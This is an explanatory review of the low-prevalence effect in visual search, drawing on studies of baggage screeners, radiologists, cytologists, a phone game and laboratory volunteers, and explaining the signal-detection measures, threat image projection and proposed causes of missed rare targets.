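# Rare Targets in Visual Search and the Insertion of Synthetic Threats

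## What do prevalence, misses and threat insertion mean?

A security officer at an airport checkpoint looks through X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs. A military analyst watches video from a drone for a particular vehicle or person. Both are doing visual search, the task of finding a target among other things, and both spend nearly all their time at work on images with no target in them. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed.

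Two kinds of software change how often a searcher encounters a target. A machine filter sorts images and passes the more suspicious ones to a person. Threat image projection, which many airports use, adds pictures of threats to X-ray images of passengers' bags. It is much less clear whether a similar practice would help analysts of military imagery.

### Searching, watching and making errors

Target prevalence is the share of searched images that contain a target. If 20 bags in 1,000 hold a prohibited item, the prevalence is 2%. Relative prevalence is how often one type of target appears compared with the other types sought in the same task. If 19 of those 20 items are knives and one is a gun, guns have a low relative prevalence. This would still be true if both types became ten times as common.

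A searcher who reports a target that is present scores a hit. Failing to report it is a miss, and reporting a target when there is none is a false alarm. Doctors usually call these two errors false negatives and false positives. The hit rate is calculated over the images with a target, and the false alarm rate over the images without one. When targets are rare, far more images have no target, so even a modest false alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

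Breast cancer screening is an example of a search for rare targets. The US Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* covers 2007 to 2013. Radiologists caught 6,367 of 7,323 cancers, a hit rate of 86.9%. They correctly cleared 1,451,753 of 1,633,101 exams without cancer, so the false alarm rate was 11.1%. That is about 181,000 false alarms, or 28 for every cancer found.

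Mammography and baggage screening also differ from what psychologists call a vigilance task, a long watch for brief, infrequent signals, as at a radar screen. In a vigilance task, a signal can come and go while the watcher's attention is elsewhere. A screening image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on, as Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The searcher therefore needs a quitting threshold, the point at which someone who has found nothing stops looking and answers no. Vigilance experiments in the 1960s had already linked rare signals to missed signals, but those signals could vanish before the watcher noticed them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, describe later experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even though they could look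 for as long as they liked.

### How rare the targets are

Officers at US airport checkpoints found 6,678 firearms in 2024. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, put the rate at 7.4 per million people screened (TSA, 2025). The rate per bag is lower because many people carry more than one. TSA counted 2.1 billion carry-on bags that year, or about 314,000 for each gun found. A screener who inspected 1,000 bags a shift would find a gun on average once every 314 shifts, which is more than a normal working year.

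That figure counts only detected guns. It leaves out the knives, explosives and other prohibited items that screeners also look for, as well as guns that got through unrecorded. Misses can also go unrecorded in medicine. Wolfe notes that a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic and never come to the researcher's attention again.

Cancers are rare in breast screening, but they are still roughly a thousand to three thousand times as common as guns discovered in carry-on bags. Wolfe gives three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, and the BCSC counts come to about 4.5 per 1,000 exams. England's rate is higher. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers detected in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000 women screened. The English programme invites women aged 50 up to 71 every three years. The women's ages may explain part of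 the difference, and so may the long interval, which gives cancers time to accumulate between visits.

Targets are much more common in laboratory experiments than in these settings. The usual baseline prevalence is 50%, and most of the "low" conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected lie between 2% and 5%, with few below 1%. Even 2% is more than twice the English cancer rate and about 6,000 times the rate of discovered guns per bag. Applying the laboratory results to a checkpoint therefore requires a large extrapolation.

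### Sensitivity and criterion

A searcher may miss a target because it looks too much like everything else. They may also miss one that looks fairly suspicious because they require stronger evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, measures these two causes separately.

The theory assumes that every image gives the searcher some evidence for a target. The amount varies among images without a target, forming a bell curve. Images with a target form a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher amount of evidence. The searcher sets a cut-off and says yes to any image above it. Sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. At c = 0 the searcher leans neither way, and at positive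 values of c the searcher leans towards no.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F are enough to calculate both numbers. The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the area under the curve lies below the mean, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. About 2.3% lies more than two standard deviations below the mean, so z(2.3%) is about −2.

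Now place the midpoint between the peaks at zero. The target curve peaks at d'/2 and the other curve at −d'/2. Hits are the part of the target curve above the cut-off, which gives z(H) = d'/2 − c. False alarms are the part of the other curve above the same cut-off, which gives z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d', and adding them leaves −2c:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

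c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A searcher with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has d' = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½[1 + (−1)] = 0. If targets become rare and the same person's hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 2.3%, d' is still 0 − (−2) = 2, but c rises to −½[0 + (−2)] = 1. The searcher now misses 50% of targets instead of 16%, although their ability to tell targets from non-targets has not changed.

Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso and colleagues found the typical laboratory pattern: a clear shift towards a stricter criterion at low prevalence and no reliable overall change in sensitivity.

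The shift is sensible by one standard, though it can look like carelessness. The table shows the results of applying the two criteria from the example to 1,000 images, first with 500 targets among them and then with 10.

| Targets in 1,000 images | Criterion | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | c = 0 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 500 | c = 1 | 250 | 12 | 262 |
| 10 | c = 0 | 2 | 158 | 160 |
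| 10 | c = 1 | 5 | 23 | 28 |

When half the images contain a target, the stricter criterion adds about 100 errors. At 1% prevalence, it removes more than 130 errors while adding three or four misses. Evans and colleagues argue that caution about very rare events usually serves people well, but they doubt that it does in medical screening. The last column counts a missed bomb and a needless bag search as one error each, although the missed bomb is far worse.

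Rarity alone does not determine the criterion, either. With the BCSC rates, the formulas give the radiologists, taken together, a d' of about 2.3 and a c of about 0.05, which is close to neutral, at a prevalence under half of 1%. Someone who only wanted to minimise errors would use a far stricter criterion. Presumably the radiologists accept 28 false alarms per cancer because missing a cancer does so much more harm than a second look. This is compatible with a low-prevalence effect, since the same radiologists might say yes even more readily if cancers were common.

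In medicine "sensitivity" means the hit rate, as Wolfe notes, whereas in the psychology of search it means d'. The difference is large, because a hit rate alone cannot distinguish good eyesight from a readiness to say yes. A person who tosses a coin for every image will score 50% hits but also 50% false alarms, which gives a d' of zero.

The formulas also assume one yes-or-no answer per image, but a real image can involve several. Wolfe gives the example of a cervical smear in which a reader correctly marks one abnormal cell, overlooks another and flags a normal one, producing a hit, a miss and a false alarm on the same slide. Researchers have separate methods for such cases.

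### Surveillance review, machine filters and inserted threats

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) review is the examination of imagery and video from drones, aircraft and satellites. In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) describe how video analysts detect, identify and track people and vehicles, recognise activities of interest, and work out how all of these relate to one another, in both live and archived footage. This is broader than the checkpoint task, and only part of it is self-paced search. An analyst can study a still satellite image for as long as time allows and can rewind an archived video, but a live feed keeps moving, so watching it is closer to a vigilance task. Video also has no obvious unit for measuring prevalence. A truck that appears for one minute in a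 ten-hour recording gives a prevalence of 100% per recording and about 0.2% per minute. Caruso and colleagues list military surveillance with radiology and airport security as a field where low-prevalence search is common, though the figures they give are for cancer screening and bags.

The RAND study recommended software that would direct analysts to the significant frames, because there was more video than people could handle. A machine filter goes further. It scores every image for the likelihood of a target, sends those above a cut-off to a person (the passed stream) and withholds the rest (the discarded stream). Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated such a filter on 114,229 past mammograms, of which 864, or 0.76%, came from women who had a cancer diagnosis within a year. The filter was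 Mirai, an open-source model that estimates breast cancer risk. At one cut-off it passed 29,009 mammograms, 641 of them with cancer, so prevalence in the passed stream rose to 2.2%, nearly three times the original level. The discarded stream of 85,220 mammograms held the other 223 cancers. The radiologist would never see those, and a miss rate based on the passed stream alone would omit them.

Threat image projection, or TIP, adds targets for screeners to find, whereas a filter removes images without targets. During normal screening, the software merges a fictional threat image, a stored X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb, with the image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports use TIP to give screeners more to find and frequent feedback on whether their answers were right. Real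 threats are too rare to provide that feedback. TIP also produces a hit rate for each screener, since the system records where every fictional threat is. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is below the minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The nearest laboratory equivalent is the probe trial, which has a known target and which researchers add to a search task to influence or measure the searcher.

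TIP does not change the prevalence of real threats. If an airport inserted a fictional threat into one bag in every 100 (an illustrative figure), a screener who encountered real guns at the rate they were found in the US in 2024 would see more than 3,000 fictional threats for every real gun.

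## How much more often are rare targets missed?

In most experiments that compare the two directly, people miss rare targets about one and a half to four times as often as common ones. In one very large dataset from a phone game, the ratio was closer to nine.

The best-known measurement comes from Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists had already worried about rarity, but these three were the first researchers in visual cognition to study it. Their displays loosely resembled X-rays of luggage, with partly transparent pictures of objects overlapping on a noisy background. Volunteers had to say whether the objects included a tool, with no time limit and an incentive to be accurate. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one,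 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

These rates are shares of the targets. As targets become rarer, the miss rate rises but the number of misses falls. Over 1,000 displays, searchers would miss 35 tools at 50% prevalence, 16 at 10% and 3 at 1%, so a supervisor who counted missed tools would think that the searchers were improving.

The miss rate rose by roughly 13 or 14 percentage points for each tenfold cut in prevalence. The fivefold cut from 50% to 10% added 9 points, equivalent to about 13 per tenfold cut, and the tenfold cut from 10% to 1% added 14. If this pattern held at lower prevalences, volunteers would miss about 44% of tools at 0.1% and 58% at 0.01%. The pattern must fail eventually, because the predicted miss rate passes 100% somewhere below one target in ten million displays, and three data points are weak evidence for any rule. Lower prevalences are also very hard to test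 in a laboratory. Even at 1%, a volunteer has to search 2,000 displays to be shown 20 tools, and a single extra miss then changes that person's miss rate by five points.

### Very rare items in a phone game

Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs of Duke University avoided this problem by using records from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game whose players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. The game had 78 prohibited items, such as water bottles and guns, and 30 of them each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found these rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

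Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) gives the sample size as more than 20 million bag searches, while APS gives it as about 200 million trials. Even 20 million searches are enough to study rare items, since an item present in one of every 1,000 bags would appear 20,000 times. A laboratory volunteer would have to search 100,000 bags to see the same item 100 times.

With so many item types, Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, could plot detection against frequency and find the shape of the relation. It was logarithmic:

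detection rate = a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Here a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold cut in frequency lowers the detection rate by b percentage points. A drop from 10% of bags to 1% should therefore lower the rate as much as a drop from 0.1% to 0.01%, although the first removes 90 appearances per 1,000 bags and the second removes less than one. The equation fit the data closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.92, which means that it accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection rates among item types.

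The players did much worse with very rare items than the 2005 experiment would suggest. Extending the rough rule from that experiment to a prevalence of 0.15% gives a miss rate of about 42%, but the players missed 73% of the items below that frequency. One likely reason is that all tools became rare together in the 2005 experiment, so a volunteer at 1% prevalence found almost nothing. In the game, each item type had its own frequency, so a player could go a very long time without seeing one item while regularly finding others. This is called low relative prevalence, and Mitroff thinks many real searches are like it. APS gives the example of mammography, where any one sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. One such sign, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases, according to Mitroff and Biggs.

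The game is weaker evidence about why players missed the rare items than the 2005 experiment, which changed how often tools appeared and kept the task the same. Some of the game's rare items may also have been smaller or harder to recognise, and players had fewer chances to learn what they looked like. A strong correlation across 78 item types cannot separate these explanations. Mitroff told APS that the team had replicated the result several times and by then had data from about 1.5 billion trials. Replication in the same game rules out chance, but not the possibility that the rare items differed in other ways.

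The players were also volunteers looking at cartoon bags, and nobody came to harm when they missed a gun. The 27% is therefore a poor estimate of how an airport officer would perform. The shape of the curve may apply to officers better than its height does, but only a test with professionals could show that.

### Airport screeners and cytologists

In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained officers as part of their final evaluation. The officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of simulated bags. In the first three sets, at most 5% of bags held a threat, and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat, and the officers learned after each bag whether they had been right. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

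The officers found a larger share of threats in the fourth set than in the first three, so their training had not removed the low-prevalence effect. They also did better in the fifth set than in the first three, which Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* described as "eagle-eye acuity" carrying over. "Acuity" is probably the wrong word, because the officers' criterion had also become more lenient, and that alone raises the hit rate.

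Wolfe and other colleagues had tried seven remedies on laboratory volunteers in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of common targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. The airport test showed that such a burst can also affect trained officers, but it did not separate how much of the improvement came from the frequent threats, the feedback or the two extra sets of practice. The officers also did the fifth set directly after the fourth, so the test provides little evidence of how they would have done a week later.

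The same article gives a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests at US airports. There is no comparable figure for a setting where threats were common, so it can't be used to work out how much of the miss rate was due to rarity.

Cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease, make a stronger test than newly trained officers, who have little experience. In 2011 Karla Evans and colleagues tested two groups of cytologists who worked in cervical cancer screening, one in Boston and one in South Wales. The cytologists judged microscope photographs of cells. Abnormal cells appeared in half of the photographs in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. The Boston group rated each image on a four-point scale from normal to abnormal, and the Welsh group also had to mark where the abnormality was. When abnormal cells were rarer, the miss rate rose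 from 17% to 30% in Boston and from 27% to 42% in South Wales. The two groups saw different images, so the higher Welsh rates don't mean that the Welsh cytologists were worse.

### Cancers slipped into a working clinic

The cytologists knew that they were taking part in an experiment. Evans and colleagues came closer to ordinary work in their 2013 study of breast cancer screening at an urban hospital. A radiologist on the team chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Over nine months, the researchers added these 100 cases, under fictitious names, to the regular batches of 14 of the hospital's radiologists. Each case went to one radiologist, so each radiologist read only about eight. The added cancers raised prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. No one reported recognising an inserted case, and the radiologists learned that a case was artificial only if they tried to file an abnormal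 report on it. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and an average of six (12%) in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

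The 30% is not an estimate of the hospital's normal miss rate, because Evans and colleagues deliberately made their set harder than usual. They included some mammograms that a radiologist had originally cleared and whose cancers were visible only in hindsight. In the BCSC records, radiologists missed about 13% of cancers. The important result is the difference between the two settings, since the cases were the same in both.

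The study's weakness is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues saw no way to avoid this. Radiologists in a clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer. Testing at low prevalence in the laboratory would be just as impractical, because a set with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 cases, and each radiologist would take 150 hours to read them at 100 cases per three hours.

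Something other than low prevalence might explain the extra misses in the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that lower motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder when they believe that the patients are real. It is harder to rule out the different consequences of errors in the two settings. A false alarm in the laboratory does not send a healthy woman back for more tests, so radiologists can more freely report anything doubtful. That alone would reduce misses there, whatever the prevalence. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

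In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory. The radiologists performed better on average in the clinic. This makes the clinical setting itself a less likely cause of the misses that Evans and colleagues found. The setting could still be responsible, because a reader's overall performance can improve while the balance between misses and false alarms shifts towards misses.

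A shift in criterion may not fully explain the extra misses in the clinic. In the laboratory, 88% hits and 27% false alarms give a d' of 1.79 and a c of −0.28. In the clinic, 70% hits and 20% false alarms give a d' of 1.37 and a c of 0.16. The criterion moved in the expected direction, but the radiologists' apparent ability to tell cancers from normal cases also fell. If only the criterion had moved, false alarms would have fallen to about 10% as misses rose to 30%. With 50 cases of each kind, the drop in d' may be noise, or something besides caution may have affected the radiologists' performance in the clinic.

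Percentage points are a poor guide to whether these professionals resisted the effect better than ordinary volunteers, because the groups started from different miss rates. The table therefore includes the fall in z(H), the hit rate converted to standard deviations.

| Searchers | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at low prevalence | Ratio | Fall in z(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools, 2005 | 7% | 30% (at 1%) | 4.3 | 0.95 |
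| Boston cytologists, 2011 | 17% | 30% (at 2% or 5%) | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| South Wales cytologists, 2011 | 27% | 42% (at 2% or 5%) | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Breast radiologists, 2013 | 12% | 30% (at about 1%) | 2.5 | 0.65 |

The drop in the professionals' hit rates was about half to two thirds as large as the drop in the volunteers'. The cytologists' drop was probably smaller partly because their targets were less rare. The radiologists faced roughly the same change in prevalence as the volunteers, and their hit rates still fell less, although their task and images were different.

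### Why an earlier radiology study found almost no effect

*Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (David Gur and colleagues, 2003) seems to contradict these findings. Fourteen readers interpreted chest X-rays in sets where the prevalence of an abnormality ranged from 2% to 28%, and prevalence did not significantly affect their accuracy. By the rough rule from the 2005 experiment, volunteers' miss rate would have been about 16 percentage points higher at 2% than at 28%, so the range was wide enough for an effect to appear.

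Most of the disagreement comes from how Gur and colleagues measured accuracy. Their readers gave each image a confidence rating. A researcher can treat any rating as a cut-off, count every image above it as a yes, and calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate. Plotting these two rates for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect discrimination.

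This area does not depend on where a reader puts the cut-off. For the searcher in the earlier example, whose d' stayed at 2 while c rose from 0 to 1, both values of c give points on the same curve, and the area under it is 92%. A study that reported only the area would show no effect of prevalence, even though the searcher's miss rate rose from 16% to 50%.

A later reanalysis of the 2003 data found that the readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a shift in criterion. The two lines of research are therefore compatible on the main point, because rarity may leave a radiologist's ability to rank images intact and still change the yes-or-no decision about whether to call a patient back. However, the 2003 result is evidence against the idea that radiologists see less well when disease is rare, which is a reason to be wary of the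 fall in d' in the mammography study.

A similar caution applies to *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, by Reed, Ryan and colleagues. They divided 22 experienced radiologists into three groups and gave each group a different idea of how many abnormal images to expect. All three groups then looked for lung nodules in the same 30 chest X-rays. What the radiologists expected did not affect their accuracy, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a trade report on the study. Here too the researchers used ROC analysis, so their main measure could have missed a change in criterion. Half the X-rays were abnormal, so the study tested the effect of being misinformed about prevalence more than the effect of searching for something rare.

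### Professionals and novices on the same task

In all of these comparisons, the professionals and volunteers did different tasks. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, gave both groups the same task. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells whose presence in the blood often indicates leukaemia. The researchers had 748 photographs of white blood cells that three specialists had classified and rated for difficulty. Their results cover 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists who review blood samples at work. The novices first practised until they got 16 of their last 20 answers right, while the professionals started straight away.

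Each photograph of a single cell appeared in the middle of the screen for two seconds, and the participant had to say whether it was a blast cell. Blasts made up half of the first 120 cells and 20% of the next 240. No one told the participants about the change. Everyone did the sequence twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without.

With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast when blasts were rarer, but the professionals shifted less. Lyu and colleagues estimated, using a statistical model, that the average criterion rose from about −0.04 at 50% prevalence to 0.55 at 20% among novices, and from about 0.01 to 0.27 among professionals. Combined with the model's estimates of d', these values imply that misses rose from about 36% to 60% among novices and from about 22% to 30% among professionals. Neither group's d' changed reliably with prevalence.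 Without feedback, neither group's criterion shifted significantly.

The professionals had much better evidence to go on than the novices, with a d' of about 1.6 against 0.6 or 0.7, and people with better evidence have less reason to rely on how common a target is. At 20% prevalence, non-targets are four times as common as targets, so a searcher makes the fewest errors by saying yes only when the evidence favours a target by more than four to one. Under the bell-curve model, that means a criterion of ln(4)/d', which is about 0.9 for the professionals and 2.3 for the novices. Both groups moved only about 25% to 30% of the way there from a neutral criterion. By that standard, they responded to rarity to nearly the same degree, and the professionals missed fewer blasts because they were better at recognising them, not because expertise gave them some immunity to rarity.

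More practice did not reduce the shift either. Lyu and colleagues compared nine professionals who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year with nine who reviewed fewer than 500. With feedback, both groups became significantly more cautious when blasts became rarer. However, with only nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a prevalence of 20% is high compared with that at a checkpoint or a breast clinic. Every cell also appeared in the same place, so participants did not have to search, and the experiment could not detect people giving up a search too early.

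Among participants who began without feedback, the professionals were also more cautious than the novices at the start. Their criterion at 50% prevalence was 0.37, while the novices' was a nearly neutral 0.04. The professionals may have brought that caution from jobs where abnormal cells are rare, although Lyu and colleagues did not know how often these participants saw blast cells at work.

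## Why do searchers miss rare targets?

In the blast-cell experiment, rarity could affect little except the decision about a single cell. In a cluttered image, people can also miss a target because they stop searching before they reach it, look straight at it without recognising it, press the wrong key or think about something else. Psychologists have proposed each of these as a cause of the low-prevalence effect.

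### Stricter decisions and shorter searches

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, varied prevalence gradually instead of comparing separate blocks of trials. The share of displays containing a target fell from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then rose back to 100% over the next 500. Miss rates, the criterion and the time people took to answer "no" changed with prevalence, but sensitivity and the time taken to find a target did not.

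People's behaviour lagged behind the true prevalence. Wolfe and Van Wert used the length of the lag to estimate that searchers judge prevalence from roughly their last four dozen trials, according to *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011).

Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity changes both the criterion a searcher applies to each item in turn and the quitting threshold. A stricter criterion would explain the extra misses and the fewer false alarms, but not why people spend less time on empty images. When Ishibashi and colleagues had 15 volunteers look for guns and knives in simulated bags, the average time before a correct "no" was 2.7 seconds at 94% prevalence, 1.5 seconds at 50% and 1.2 seconds at 6%. Misses rose from 2% to 6% to 15% as prevalence fell, while d' was 3.6 at both extremes.

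Eye tracking shows directly that people search less when targets are rare. In *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, Peltier and Becker (2017) asked students to look for a T among 24 letter-like shapes. When students could search for as long as they liked, they looked at an average of 12.9 different items at 90% prevalence, 9.6 at 50% and 7.3 at 10%. The students found 82%, 67% and 44% of the targets, respectively.

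The quitting threshold also depends on how long targets take to find. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers controlled this time by using an eye tracker to add a target after the search had begun. When targets turned up after about two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds sooner than in a control experiment that didn't add targets mid-search. People seem to learn from experience how long a successful search takes and stop soon after that.

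Searchers who quit without finding a target sometimes guess yes, although the two-threshold model assumes they always answer no. In *prevalence based decisions undermine visual search* (2013), searchers could click on the target to earn a bonus or press a button for "present". They often gave up the bonus and pressed the button, especially when targets were common. Peltier and Becker removed some displays after five fixations (pauses of the eye) and asked for an answer. When these displays had no target, students guessed yes 68% of the time at 90% prevalence and 6% of the time at 10%. People who quit early on a rare target will therefore almost never report it by guessing.

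### Pressing "no" out of habit

A screener who has answered no 200 times in a row may press the same key again before fully registering a gun. Fleck and Mitroff tested this idea in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

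| Miss rate | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction key, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction key, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

People with the correction key corrected most of their misses of the rarest tools without being told they were wrong. Those without it slowed down by about 160 milliseconds after a miss, as if they had noticed the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the prevalence effect came largely from people pressing a response key too soon, and that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct their responses.

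The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% in the group with the key. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people, each shown 20 of the rarest tools, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect. The task was also quick and easy. The pictures did not overlap, and answers took less than three seconds on average. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty keypresses explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

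Later experiments found that this explanation doesn't hold for every search. Rich and colleagues (2008) compared an easy search for a line at an odd angle with a hard search among letters. In both, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Making people wait before they answered removed the effect in the easy search but not in the hard one. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people frequently missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their answers. Habitual keypresses cause misses in fast, simple tasks, including many laboratory ones, but they are a poor explanation for missing a knife under a laptop.

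### Looking without recognising

Eye trackers let researchers separate targets that people never looked at from targets that they looked at and rejected. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which people never looked at the target in 76% of all misses at 10% prevalence. People also miss common targets without looking at them, so this figure doesn't show what share of the extra misses when targets are rare came from stopping early.

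The remaining 24% must have another cause, which Hout and colleagues isolated in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015). Besides an ordinary search with eye tracking, they used rapid serial presentation, in which pictures appear in quick succession at a pace set by the computer, so viewers cannot end a trial early. People still missed rare targets more often than common ones, so rarity must affect recognition as well as how long people search.

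This may be the stricter criterion applied to individual items. Becker and colleagues cite earlier findings that at low prevalence people looked at non-targets more briefly and at targets for longer, as though each item started out closer to "not a target" and they needed more evidence to decide otherwise. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) propose a slightly different mechanism, in which viewers inspect each item for a limited time. If rarity shortens that time, they move on before the target has registered. Under either mechanism, a person can look at a gun and not report it, so counting such misses doesn't show which mechanism caused them.

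### Displays that never stop

Becker and colleagues removed the chance to quit a search early. One group watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key on seeing the target, a T or an L. They had no key for reporting that the target was absent. Another group saw still displays of the same shapes for six seconds each. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the still displays, or of the matching six-second stretches of animation. If early quitting causes most of the effect of rarity on misses, that effect should have nearly vanished in the animation.

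Going from 40% to 10% prevalence lowered the hit rate by about 4 percentage points with still displays and 6 with moving ones. A habit of pressing "no" cannot explain the drop with moving displays, because that task had no "no" key. In a second experiment, people looked for both letters at once, with one present in 40% of displays and the other in 10%. Overall prevalence was 50% for everyone, which should keep the quitting threshold constant, but the hit rate was still lower for the rarer letter (37% against 41%).

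Becker and colleagues explain this with an activation threshold. In their account, searchers use peripheral vision to score each item roughly on how much it stands out and how much it resembles the target, then look closely only at items above the threshold. If rarity raises the threshold, fewer items qualify, so the searcher runs out of candidates sooner and quits when the image is still, or lets the target pass without inspecting it closely when the image is moving. The results of Peltier and Becker's experiment fit the idea of a rough first pass, since at 10% prevalence students looked at 30% of the items and found 44% of the targets.

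The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The standard error on the difference between the still and moving effects works out at about 4 points, as large as the effect with still displays, so the moving effect could have been half or twice the size of the still one without the experiment showing it. Without eye tracking, the experiment also can't show whether viewers who missed a target had looked away from the screen, which would be a kind of quitting, or had looked at the target and rejected it. The experiment is good evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can't end a trial, but weak evidence about why.

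*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* gives another reason to expect the two tasks to differ somewhat. People searching separate images can make guesses such as "most images have a target, so this one probably does." A person watching a continuous stream never has to judge whether a particular image has a target, so any part of the effect that comes from guessing should shrink.

### Mind wandering

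Searching hundreds of empty images is boring, and a bored searcher may stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested how much of the effect such lapses could explain. They analysed data from 60 people who searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They received no feedback, because people who knew they had just missed a target might blame mind wandering.

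People who said their minds had wandered missed more targets and raised more false alarms. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models with and without a direct effect of prevalence. For displays with a target, the models without that effect fit best.

Several of the results cast doubt on the title. The best-fitting model for those displays also left out any effect of prevalence on mind wandering, and without that effect, mind wandering cannot explain why searchers miss rare targets more often. Some of the differences in fit were well within their margins of error. When the researchers estimated all the effects together, prevalence still had a direct effect on misses. Dewis and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their title, that rarity increases mind wandering, that searchers whose minds wander miss more targets, and that rarity also has some effect of its own.

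Even the first step in that argument has weak support. If long runs of empty displays are boring, people in the low-prevalence group should report more mind wandering after empty displays, but the difference between the groups was clear only after displays with a target. Some people may have realised they had just missed a T and so reported mind wandering. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers often knew about their misses without feedback, so withholding feedback may not have prevented this.

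Mind wandering also cannot explain why people search for less time when targets are rare. People took slightly longer to answer no correctly when their minds were wandering, whereas rarity makes people answer no faster. Mind wandering may well add misses, though, and Dewis and colleagues suspect that their frequent questions kept people more alert than usual.

### How strict should a searcher be?

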